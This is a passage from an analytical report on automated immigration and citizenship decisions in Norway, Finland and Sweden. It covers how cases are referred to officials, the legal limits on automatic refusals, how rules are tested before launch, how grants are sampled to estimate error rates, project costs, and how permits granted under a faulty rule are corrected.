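Both kinds of rule can be explained, but an explanation such as "Your bank balance is below the required amount" is more useful than "Officers approved fewer applications like yours", because only the first gives the applicant a legal reason and something to correct. Applicants in Canada would receive neither explanation, because the department keeps all its rules secret, including those written by officers, to prevent fraud. Migri publishes its criteria, so secrecy is partly a choice and not required by the technique.

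An agency can correct a fixed rule by rewriting one condition and rechecking the files it affected. It can delete a rule derived from past decisions just as easily, but the pattern remains in those decisions and may return through another feature when the agency retrains the model. Rules written by people can be fragile too. When staff at Croydon temporarily deleted one question from the streaming tool, applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber.

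The streaming tool raised the problem of unequal treatment even though it was a set of yes/no questions with no machine learning. Sorting is unequal because it uses other people's conduct to judge an applicant. Two visitors with the same income, job and travel plans can face different scrutiny because of how other people of their nationality behaved. A fixed rule about funds would treat them alike, but a fixed rule can also discriminate if it tests nationality.

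An agency that needs to sort applications could reduce the harm by holding every route to the same time limit and hiding the rating from the officer who decides. Home Office managers objected to hiding the rating and told Neal's inspectors that an officer who does not know about a risk may overlook it. Their guidance gives senior officers access to the risk profiles but forbids them to base their assessment on the routing. A more workable compromise might be to tell the officer the specific fact that needs checking, such as an employer whose name has appeared on forged bank statements, but not the overall rating.

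## What happens to a case sent to an official

When an automated system refers a case to an official, it has usually resolved most of the case already. For example, it may refer a citizenship application only because it found no language test. Unless the referral includes that reason, the official has to review the whole application from the beginning instead of checking only the language requirement.

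### What a referral should carry

A referral should list the conditions the system has cleared, the condition that stopped the case and the data behind each finding. For Carmen, the invented exchange student who attached four months of bank statements instead of six, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Carmen's case |
|---|---|
| Cleared | Rules 1–6 and 8 by the system, rule 9 (register checks) by an official, each with a date |
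| Stopped | Rule 7, funds: missing data |
| Data used | Bank statements for March to June 2026 and the sum required on the day of the check |
| Rules applied | The version in force since 3 June 2026 |
| Next step | Ask for the two missing statements |

The dates matter because a cleared condition can lapse while the case waits, as a Norwegian police certificate does after three months. The record also shows who or what cleared each condition, so anyone tracing a mistake knows where to look. The last line states the official's task but does not predict the outcome, because a note such as "probable refusal" would cause the same problem as Britain's red and green ratings.

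UDI's caseworker system, Uma, already separates cleared conditions from open ones. But the police register their part of the case in DUF, the older database, where officials also write refusals and handle appeals. A-2 Norge and Menon Economics found that officials need both systems for a manual assessment, and that UDI has to keep the data consistent between them.

A record like Carmen's is most useful early in the process. Under the old routine, officials normally took the oldest case in DUF first, so they might not notice a missing document until the case reached the front of the queue. If the system lists the missing document when the application arrives, the agency can ask for it at once and the applicant can send it while waiting.

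### Handing a case back

Once the official has settled the open question, the case can return to the automated track. In UDI's project, which was built around this return, the system checks every condition, an official assesses any it could not clear, and the system then resumes processing the case.

The Finnish Immigration Service (Maahanmuuttovirasto 2022) told parliament's Administration Committee that separate algorithms check the conditions and a decision algorithm then examines the results. This structure suits returning a case to the automated system after an official has reviewed it, because the official's finding can presumably replace one result without changing the others.

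Finnish law allows an automated decision after an official has assessed whatever requires discretion, and student permits work this way. The Finnish Immigration Service appears to be stricter in citizenship cases. It tells applicants that an automated decision is not possible if a register lacks some of the information and an official has to examine whether they meet a condition for citizenship. The law does not seem to require this. Perhaps the agency sees little benefit in returning a case to the automated system when an official already has the file open and can confirm the decision in a few more minutes.

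In October 2020 UDI estimated that a fully automated citizenship case saved 1.9 hours of work and an easy, partly automated one only a quarter of an hour. Officials apparently spend most of their time on the question the system cannot answer, or on getting to know the file. Saving a quarter of an hour on each of 10,000 cases would still free 2,500 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work. Several people at UDI told the evaluators that partial automation brought substantial savings and deserved more attention, but the project had no target for it.

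Handing a case back to the system also creates a risk that nobody considers the file as a whole, because the official checks one condition and the system checks the others. For example, an official examining a doubtful passport might notice that the address on the form does not match the one in an attached letter. The system may have used the population register to clear the residence condition. The official needs to be able to reopen that condition or keep the case.

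UDI's project plan left the agency to define which kinds of case could leave the fully automated track. Individual officials also need the power to remove a case, because new information can arrive that no rule anticipated. This should raise no legal difficulty in Finland, where the government described the general law as permitting automated decisions without obliging authorities to make them. Officials should not be equally free to put cases on the automated track. The government's draft required authorities to select automated cases by rules based on the law, so an official could not override a referral trigger merely because a case looked sound.

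Officials should have to give a written reason for taking a case out of automated processing. Otherwise, an official could slow down applicants of one nationality without leaving a record, and the agency would not learn which problems its rules had missed.

### Why officials make the refusals

Before refusing an application because there is no language test on record, a Norwegian caseworker checks whether an exception applies and can write to the applicant to ask for missing evidence. If the applicant's identity is unclear, UDI can ask the police to hold an interview. Any of these steps may turn an apparent refusal into a grant.

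UDI's figures suggest that officials grant most of the citizenship cases that its system does not. In 2021 officials decided about 26,000 such cases. UDI granted 95 per cent of that year's 45,000 citizenship cases and refused about 2,250, so officials must have granted nearly 24,000 of theirs. The calculation is rough because the total includes some appeals. If the system had refused everyone it could not clear, it would have turned away about ten people who qualified for every one who did not.

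The applicant must also have a chance to respond before a refusal. A system can send the letter and wait for the reply, but someone has to interpret the reply. In *Automated decision making and deportation*, a law article that draws mainly on Australian cases, Tian, McFarland and Guo (2025) describe a fair hearing as a reasonable opportunity to present one's case before the decision. They warn that a system may be unable to take in what a person adds about health or family. The agency then has to decide how to weigh that information against the system's result.

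Officials sometimes refuse applications without hearing the applicant first, and Migri's lawyers found unlawful refusals of this kind among its 2022 cases. A referral record could reduce such mistakes if the system blocked a refusal until the official had entered what they asked, when the applicant replied and which exceptions they considered.

### Sweden's automatic refusals

The Swedish Migration Agency automatically refuses one kind of request, the request to decide a delayed case. Under section 12 of the Administrative Procedure Act, anyone who has waited six months for a first decision can make this request in writing. The agency then has four weeks to decide the case or refuse the request. If it refuses, the applicant can appeal, and the citizenship application stays open.

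At first the agency refused nearly all these requests without looking at them. *Ny granskning av Migrationsverkets hantering av dröjsmålstalan enligt 12 § förvaltningslagen* (2025), a decision by the parliamentary ombudsman (JO) in case 9043-2024, describes the ombudsman's criticism of this practice in an earlier case. The ombudsman, Per Lennerbrant, had found that the agency had fixed the outcome in advance, that its refusals did not give the circumstances that decided the matter, and that only a few cases reached a caseworker for individual assessment. He had called this a circumvention of the law.

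The agency changed its routine in September 2021. Staff now sort the requests first and pick out cases they can decide within four weeks. They also set aside cases the agency considers substantially delayed. After 28 days the system refuses the rest. Applicants can see from the standard text of the refusal whether work on their case has begun.

If a document is missing, the agency's timetable makes any other result unlikely. A passport usually takes 7 to 14 days to arrive after the agency asks for it. A caseworker then takes a day or two to request anything else, and the applicant usually has 21 days to reply. If the applicant uses all 21 days, these steps usually take at least 29 days, before anyone has drafted a decision.

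In September 2025 Lennerbrant accepted the new routine as a borderline case. The refusals gave little explanation, but they probably included what the agency knew about the delay, and the sorting involved some assessment of each case. Because of that assessment, Lennerbrant gave no separate weight to a system having issued the refusals.

This gives limited support to automatic refusals in general. The only question was whether the agency was delaying a case needlessly, and a wrong answer left the applicant waiting but did not end the application. Even so, the routine barely passed. A refusal of citizenship or a residence permit would need much fuller reasons and a closer look at the facts.

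The agency's system always sent automatic refusals to the applicant's registered address, and only manual decisions could go anywhere else. In the case behind the complaint, the applicant's representative therefore never received the refusal. JO called this unacceptable and held that the limits of a computer system do not excuse it. A representative who does not know about a refusal cannot advise on an appeal. The agency could easily prevent the mistake with a rule that holds back every automatic letter in a case with a representative until the system can address it correctly.

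### Refusals combined with removal

A permit refusal can come with a decision to remove the person from the country. HE 276/2022, Finland's bill on rectification, left challenges to these combined decisions to the courts, because the government saw no good reason to make someone challenge two linked decisions through two procedures.

The bill's figures show how differently people react to the two kinds of decision. They cover the work permits that the bill would have opened to review:

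| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit decisions | 4,838 | 6,423 |
| Appeals | 92 | 62 |
| Appeals that also involved removal | 39 | 24 |
| Removal decisions possibly linked to these permits | 42 | 28 |

Over the two years, people appealed 63 of about 70 decisions involving removal, or nine in ten, compared with less than 1 per cent of all other permit decisions. The removal figures are only indicative, since some people had another application open and the removal may have been part of that one. But the gap is so wide that an internal review would probably have delayed most removal cases on their way to court without settling them.

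Removal also requires an individual assessment of matters such as family ties and health, and a register holds little evidence about these. Australia's government recognised this problem in 2001, when it introduced its power to automate migration decisions. In the explanatory memorandum, quoted by Tian and colleagues, it suggested that computers might never be suitable for cancelling visas, because cancellation depends on discretionary factors. This was only a statement of intent, as the section itself contains no such limit.

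Tian and colleagues consider making human thought a legal requirement for decisions. A removal decision that no official had thought about could then be unenforceable, and the person facing removal could challenge it on that ground. The idea has some basis in Australian case law, where courts have generally understood a decision to involve both a mental process and a final, outward act.

The requirement that an official go through a mental process to reach a decision can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter asking for about 839,000 Australian dollars, which was about 317,000 less than the assessed tax and interest. The taxpayer paid and thought the matter was closed. The tax office later demanded the rest, and most of the judges agreed that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the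 necessary mental process. The dissenting judge objected that an authority should not be able to disown what it had presented as a decision.

In immigration, that reasoning could let an agency disown an automated grant after someone had moved to another country because of it. Australian migration law avoids this by treating the computer's output as the minister's decision, but that also removes the protection against automatic refusals. The law could provide both protections by making automated grants binding and requiring a person to decide on removal and other adverse outcomes.

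The American and British systems that Tian and colleagues describe select people for attention or recommend what an official should do. None of them issues removal orders by itself. The article's warnings about fully automated removal therefore concern a possible future. The more immediate question is how far officials follow the recommendations.

### Who waits longest

Nearly 28,000 citizenship cases were waiting at UDI in April 2022. At just under two hours each, they would have taken one person up to 33 years to process. The system could grant some of them later, but only if UDI improved its rules or the law changed.

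Many people in this queue, such as those from countries with unreliable passports, probably also had the most to gain from a quick answer. Nordic citizens had the easiest route through the automated track, but A-2 Norge and Menon Economics point out that a Norwegian passport and the right to vote in parliamentary elections may mean less to a Swede than to a Somali.

How UDI divided its staff also affected the wait. From 2022, one team took new cases and another worked on those from before 1 January. The split was meant to stop a new queue from forming, but the team on new cases could handle only about half of what came in, and processing times began to vary far more.

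Suppose 100 referred cases arrive each month, officials decide 100 a month, and 600 are waiting. If officials always take the oldest case, everyone waits six months. Now suppose half the officials decide 50 new cases a month as they arrive, while the other half work on the old ones. The remaining 50 new cases join the queue. The queue stays at 600, but officials clear only 50 of its cases a month, so the people in it wait a year. The average wait is still six months because half of all applicants now hardly wait at all.

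Taking the oldest case first is fairer, as long as someone checks every file for missing documents when it arrives. An agency that wants a fast lane for easy referrals could set a maximum wait for all other cases and move staff to them as they approach that limit. A case should keep its original application date when it leaves the automated track, so that a referral does not send the applicant to the back of a second queue.

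Automatic grants that overtake older cases are less of a problem, because they take no official's time from the people still waiting. But the agency still makes choices that affect fairness. If it first improves the rules for applicants who already do well, the others wait longer than if it had dealt with their problem first.

Automation helps referred applicants only if the agency uses the hours it saves to work on their cases. The Norwegian Directorate of Immigration (UDI) had promised to cut seven positions and took them out of its caseworker budget, assuming about 19,000 applications a year. When far more people applied, it received an extra 45.3 million kroner for citizenship cases in 2022. Without that money, referred applicants would have faced a longer queue with fewer caseworkers.

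Letting applicants ask for priority does not solve the problem either. At the end of 2024 Sweden had 88,800 open citizenship cases, and applicants had requested a decision in most of those older than six months. A request prompts staff to run checks and ask for the passport, which moves that case forward. But when most applicants make requests, these can hardly speed up the queue as a whole, and applicants who don't know they have this right fall behind.

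### How officials read the system's signals

An official can trust the system too much by accepting a condition it wrongly marked as met, or by treating the referral itself as a sign that something is wrong with the applicant. There is little direct evidence on how often immigration staff do either.

In the United States, immigration enforcement uses a Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain or release someone. According to Tian and colleagues, it almost always recommends detention. In Britain, a tool called IPIC suggests what enforcement caseworkers should do next, and they are supposed to check in other systems whether the suggestion fits. Documents released by the Home Office indicate that age and nationality may influence the suggestions. Their article relies on earlier reports about both tools and gives no figures for how often officials follow a wrong recommendation.

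Older evidence from immigration offices is mixed on whether officers follow a system's rating. Croydon's officers reportedly granted nearly every application rated green, but some British officers later ignored the CARS result. High agreement doesn't by itself show that officers defer to the system, since the system may have been right. To test for deference, an agency would need cases in which it knows the system was wrong.

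Officials may grow more suspicious of applicants as automation improves, even if the applicants stay the same. In 2020, when UDI's system granted few citizenship cases, officials refused roughly 7 per cent of the cases they decided. In 2021 the system took many more of the easy grants, and the share that officials refused rose to about 9 per cent. If the system had reached its original target of 70 per cent, officials would have refused about 17 per cent of the remaining cases. An official who sees only these cases could easily conclude that applicants have become less honest or less qualified.

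Training can include these figures. Referrals can also help by giving a specific reason, since a label such as "failed automatic check" invites distrust. Officials who decide referred cases could also spend some time on files that the system would have granted, to stay familiar with ordinary applications.

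## Testing, approving and monitoring the rules

Nobody reviews an automated grant before it goes out, so an agency has to check the rules that produce it. It can test the rules before launch and recheck some of the results afterwards. Finland's Information Management Act requires both.

### Duties under the Finnish act

The duties are in chapter 6a of the act, which took effect on 1 May 2023. The text is in the amending act, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), in Suomen säädöskokoelma, Finland's official statute collection.

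| Section | What the authority must do |
|---|---|
| 28a | Document the processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, and record who is responsible for which duty |
| 28b | Make sure, before launch and at every change, that the system matches the documented rules |
| 28c | Monitor the decisions for mistakes, and act without delay on any error that could affect an outcome |
| 28d | Make a formal deployment decision before launch |
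| 28e | Publish the current deployment decision on its website and explain how it uses automation |
| 28f | Make sure that the data are correct and up to date |

Section 28b requires a system to match its documents, but a system that does so can still break the law if the people who wrote the rules misread the statute. The main protection against this before launch is the approver's check, required by section 28a, that the content of the documents is lawful. The documents must explain how the procedure avoids discrimination, how each matter is investigated and the applicant heard, and how reasons are given or why they may be left out. Migri's explanation of how it avoids discrimination should include why an old asylum claim prevents a student's application from being decided automatically.

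The authority must name one person responsible for quality before launch and when changes are made, and one responsible for monitoring and errors. The act doesn't require these to be different people, or bar either of them from having written the rules. Agencies would still benefit from separating the roles, since people tend to overlook gaps in their own work. Section 28g extends the criminal liability of civil servants to other public employees who carry out these tasks, which partly answers parliament's old question of who is responsible for a mistake in a case that nobody looked at.

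### What a deployment decision contains

Migri publishes a deployment decision for each automated case type. It has replaced the one for first student permits twice, in May 2024 and June 2026. Under section 28d, an authority must make a new decision whenever a change requires it to reassess whether it may automate. Deployment decisions made under the same act by the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) and the social insurance institution Kela show the form such decisions take.

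PRH's *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2024) covers sole traders who report online that they have closed their business. The seven-page decision explains why these notices rarely call for discretion and lists the ones that still go to an official, for example when there is a registered mortgage on the business, there is reason to doubt the information, or the office must decide another pending notice at the same time. It names six supporting documents, including the processing rules, the quality control plan and an assessment of data protection risks. A team leader presented the decision and a director approved it on 20 August 2024, six days before launch.

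Kela's *Korkeakouluopintotuen automaattiset lakkautuspäätökset VIRTA-tietojen perusteella* (2024) describes a system that automatically ends student aid once a month for people who have graduated or, at universities of applied sciences, dropped out. Kela reports that it tested the system thoroughly against the processing rules before launch. Since then, it has monitored quality mainly by picking "some" automated decisions at random for manual review. Kela used the same wording a year later for its decision on housing allowance.

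Neither authority gives a sample size, a test result or an error rate, and the act doesn't require them to. Outsiders can therefore see who approved the system and which cases it leaves to officials, but not how well it works. An immigration agency could easily also publish how many cases it tested and how many errors it found.

### Tests before launch

One test is to run the new rules on files that officials have already decided. Suppose an agency does this with 2,000 student applications and gets these results:

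| | System would grant | System would refer |
|---|---|---|
| Officials granted | 1,100 | 760 |
| Officials refused | 3 | 137 |

The three applications that officials refused but the system would grant matter most. The system may have missed a problem, the official may have refused unlawfully, or the law may have changed since, and someone has to read each file to find out which. Refusals are rare in the case types that suit automation, so an agency learns more by running every refusal from the past few years through the system than by adding more random files.

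A replay of past cases can't reveal a mistake in the rules if officials made the same mistake, because the results will agree. It must also use the data as they stood on the day of the original decision. If an applicant was refused in 2023 for not meeting the language requirement and passed a test in 2024, a replay using today's register would produce a grant and make a sound rule look faulty.

Boundary cases are invented applications on either side of a limit, such as requests for 24 and 25 months for a two-year degree. They are good for finding programming errors, such as treating a failed database search as "no record". Each of the nine rules in the worked example for student permits can be met, fail or lack data, which gives 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations. An agency doesn't need to test them all. It can test one case with no problems, 18 in which one rule fails or lacks data, and 144 in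 which two rules do. These 163 cases would show whether the system misses any problem or whether one problem prevents it from detecting another.

Invented test cases, or synthetic data, contain only the difficulties their writers thought of. A-2 Norge and Menon Economics report that errors reached UDI's live citizenship system because the project had relied too heavily on synthetic data. The project's final report recommended testing partly with real data. UDI also had separate suppliers for the application form, the old case database and the new caseworker system. The suppliers did not test the whole chain well enough before delivery, so UDI's testers found many errors the suppliers should have caught.

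The third method is a trial in which the system drafts every decision and an official approves it before it takes effect. Migri's use of assistive automation from 2020 amounted to a long trial of this kind. Such a trial works only if officials actually check the drafts, but Migri's guidance called for rechecking only in exceptional cases.

An agency can measure how well officials check draft decisions by planting drafts with known errors and intercepting any that officials miss before they are sent. If officials stop 30 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 60 per cent of real errors that are equally hard to spot. Finding six real errors during the trial would then suggest that there were about ten in total.

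However carefully officials check the results of a trial, they won't find a fault that none of its applications trigger. If a fault affects one application in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that a trial of 1,000 applications will include no affected cases. A trial in a quiet month may also miss the kinds of application that arrive before the academic year begins.

UDI supplemented its tests with a risk analysis, which grew from 23 risks to 27. Three concerned poor data, including the risk of wrongly granting citizenship in a case with security implications. The head of information security accepted the analysis in 2019, before the technical solution existed, and recommended a new review once the solution was built. UDI updated the analysis until September 2020, but A-2 Norge and Menon Economics found no sign that anyone had done this review.

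### What Norway's citizenship system cost

In spring 2019, UDI planned to introduce the system at the beginning of 2020. The final delivery came in October 2020, ten months later than planned and seven months later than a revised plan from September 2019. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but A-2 Norge and Menon Economics think the project would have been late anyway, probably finishing in June. The application form was late, which held up testing of the systems that depended on it. Other delays came from neighbouring projects, complicated rules and difficult cooperation. The steering group learned little of this from the monthly reports, in which the project's traffic-light status stayed green for a long time and then suddenly turned red.

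The budget rose by about 40 per cent:

| Item | Original budget (million kroner) | Final budget (million kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and caseworker system | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| Application form | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Project management | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Help from other suppliers | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Electronic exchange of information | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Test management | – | 0.8 |
| Total | 25.0 | 35.2 |

The cost of project management more than doubled because the work lasted ten months longer than planned. The original budget had no separate item for managing the tests.

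UDI's finance unit put actual purchases at 33.9 million kroner, mostly for consultants' hours. That figure excludes the time of staff at UDI, the police and the foreign ministry, which nobody added up. The project also passed unfinished tasks to the team that maintains the system, which made the delay and the overspending look smaller than they were.

In return, UDI cut seven caseworker posts. At the 833,172 kroner per post it had assumed in 2018, this saved about 5.8 million kroner a year. But from 2022 UDI also budgeted 7 million kroner a year to run and maintain its automation systems. Even if citizenship accounted for only part of that sum, the savings from the seven posts alone would have taken many years to cover the cost of the project. A-2 Norge and Menon Economics point out that moving costs from one part of an agency to another saves nothing overall.

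The larger benefit came when applications rose after Norway allowed dual citizenship. UDI received an extra 70.3 million kroner for citizenship cases in 2021 and 2022, and estimated that it would have needed 100.4 million without automation, a saving of 30.1 million. UDI may have assumed that automating 30 per cent of cases cut the cost by 30 per cent, since 70.3 million divided by 0.7 is 100.4 million. If so, the estimated saving is probably too high, because the system takes the easiest cases, which would have taken officials less time than the rest.

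UDI put the total benefits at 37.1 million kroner. Purchases for development and the budget for running the systems in 2021 and 2022 came to 61.2 million. Some of the running costs were for other case types, and the savings continue after 2022, so the project may still pay for itself. The evaluators concluded that they could not determine how profitable it had been, but they judged the finished system a success, partly because of what UDI learned from building it.

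### Checking a sample of grants

After launch, an agency can estimate its error rate by choosing automated grants at random and having officials assess them again from the beginning. Suppose they check 300 grants and find no errors. If 1 per cent of all grants were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. The agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same limit.

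A rate just under 1 per cent could still mean a lot of mistakes. UDI made 19,000 automated citizenship decisions in 2021, and 1 per cent of those is 190. Lower limits require much larger samples:

| Grants checked | Errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

UDI expected to save 1.9 hours on each automated citizenship case. If a full recheck takes that long, 300 checks would take about a third of one person's working year. Checking 3,000 would take one person more than three years, nearly half of the staff time UDI saved by cutting seven posts.

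The calculation assumes that officials recognise every error they see and that the rules stay the same. If officials notice only half the errors, the limit for 300 clean checks doubles to about 2 per cent. Once the agency changes a rule, it can learn little from checks of earlier grants about cases granted under the new version.

A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only a small group. Suppose 5 per cent of grants depend on a newly coded exception and a tenth of those are wrong. Those errors affect only 0.5 per cent of all grants, so a random sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the agency instead draws 60 cases from the group that depends on the exception, the chance of missing the fault falls to 0.2 per cent.

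UDI's regular quality control targets case types where staff expect serious errors. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but the results can't give an error rate for all cases. UDI also did so few checks that a case type could go unchecked for many years, according to A-2 Norge and Menon Economics. It had no good way to store the results so that it could follow trends, though it was developing new tools for this in 2022.

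### Checking referred cases too

An agency that samples only its grants will learn when the system is too generous, but not when it is too cautious. An unnecessary referral usually ends in a correct decision, so it doesn't look like an error. The official who closes a referred case could record whether settling it required any judgment or any information the system didn't have. If it required neither, the system could have granted the application.

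If an agency checks 200 referred cases and finds that 50 did not need an official, the true share of unnecessary referrals is probably between 19 and 31 per cent. Among the roughly 26,000 citizenship cases that UDI's officials decided in 2021, that share would mean 5,000 to 8,000 people waited for an official unnecessarily. A high grant rate among referred cases would not prove that the referrals were unnecessary, because officials may have had to weigh evidence before granting them.

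Referred cases can also reveal that the system may be granting other applications wrongly. An official who opens a file because of a missing bank statement may find that the system wrongly marked another condition as met. The same rule has probably produced the same error in cases that no official saw. The agency should correct the file and report the error to the people responsible for the rules.

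### Why few appeals prove little

Migri made 42,300 decisions with assistive automation in 2021, and these drew 17 appeals, or about one in 2,500. The Finnish Government attributes the low rate partly to the system drafting only grants, so the rate is limited evidence of the quality of the decisions.

If 1 per cent of the 42,300 decisions had been wrong grants, 423 people would have received a permit or citizenship they did not qualify for, and none of them would have had a reason to appeal. The number of appeals could therefore have been 17 whether the share of wrong grants was zero or 5 per cent. The appeal figure also comes from a period when an official still confirmed every decision, so it does not measure how the system performs alone.

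Complaints are more useful when a system can refuse people or end their benefits. A student whose aid stops by mistake will notice when the money doesn't arrive. The Finnish Government expected rectification requests to help Migri quickly correct faults in its automated process, because the requests would go directly to the agency.

People whose applications are granted may not know whether the system used the right data, a risk the Finnish Government discussed in its bill for the general law. Section 53g of that law therefore requires an authority that issues no written decision to tell the person which data the automated decision used. This helps honest applicants correct errors in a register.

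Migri's monitoring of student permits may also reveal some that were wrongly granted. In a letter to students, reproduced in Uniarts Helsinki's *Migri informs*, Migri says it can check permits granted to degree students since 1 June 2022 against registers of benefits, studies and population data. It would need the original data to tell whether the system made a mistake or the student's circumstances changed later.

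### When a faulty rule has already granted permits

Suppose an agency discovers on 20 April that one of its rules has been faulty since 1 March. When a search for earlier removal decisions failed, the rule treated the result as "none found". The system granted 2,400 permits in that time. The agency could deal with the problem in this order:

1. Stop the rule and send new cases to officials. If the agency can't switch off one rule safely, it should stop automated decisions for the whole case type.
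2. Find every case that the faulty version decided. Here the search logs show that 180 of the 2,400 searches failed.
3. Repeat those searches. In this example 176 find nothing and four find a removal decision.
4. Have an official assess each of the four cases and decide what to do about the permit.
5. Correct the rule, test it again and look for the same mistake in other case types.

The Finnish act supports most of this work. For at least five years after each decision, an authority must be able to show which rules it applied and at which stages a person took part. Without that record, it might have to reopen all its grants after finding an error. The authority must also document the error, its effects and what it did about them, although the act, as published in Suomen säädöskokoelma, does not require it to publish that record. Citizenship has no expiry date, so five years may be too short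 for those decisions, and an agency has good reason to keep a longer record of which rules it applied.

Section 28c requires the authority to correct the procedure, but other laws govern the correction of individual decisions. The Finnish Government notes in its bill that the Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to correct its own decisions only in certain situations. Section 50 of the act generally requires the person's consent to a correction that leaves them worse off, unless the error is obvious and the person caused it. Immigration law may add grounds for withdrawing a permit, so the official has to check both laws.

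The four people in the example could be in very different situations. One may only share a name with the person who received the removal decision. Another's decision may be so old that it no longer affects the right to a permit. A third may have declared the decision on the form, in which case the agency had the information and the applicant did nothing wrong. If the fourth denied ever receiving one, the argument for withdrawal is much stronger.

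Finnish authorities must also protect legitimate expectations, so people should normally be able to rely on an official decision. Their claim to this protection grows the longer they have relied on the decision, so a second-year student has a stronger claim than one who has not yet travelled. If a student now meets the condition the system failed to check, withdrawing the permit would achieve very little.

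Citizenship decisions carry even greater risks because some countries end a person's citizenship when they acquire another. Someone who held another country's passport when Finland's system granted their application could therefore become stateless if the agency later withdrew the grant.
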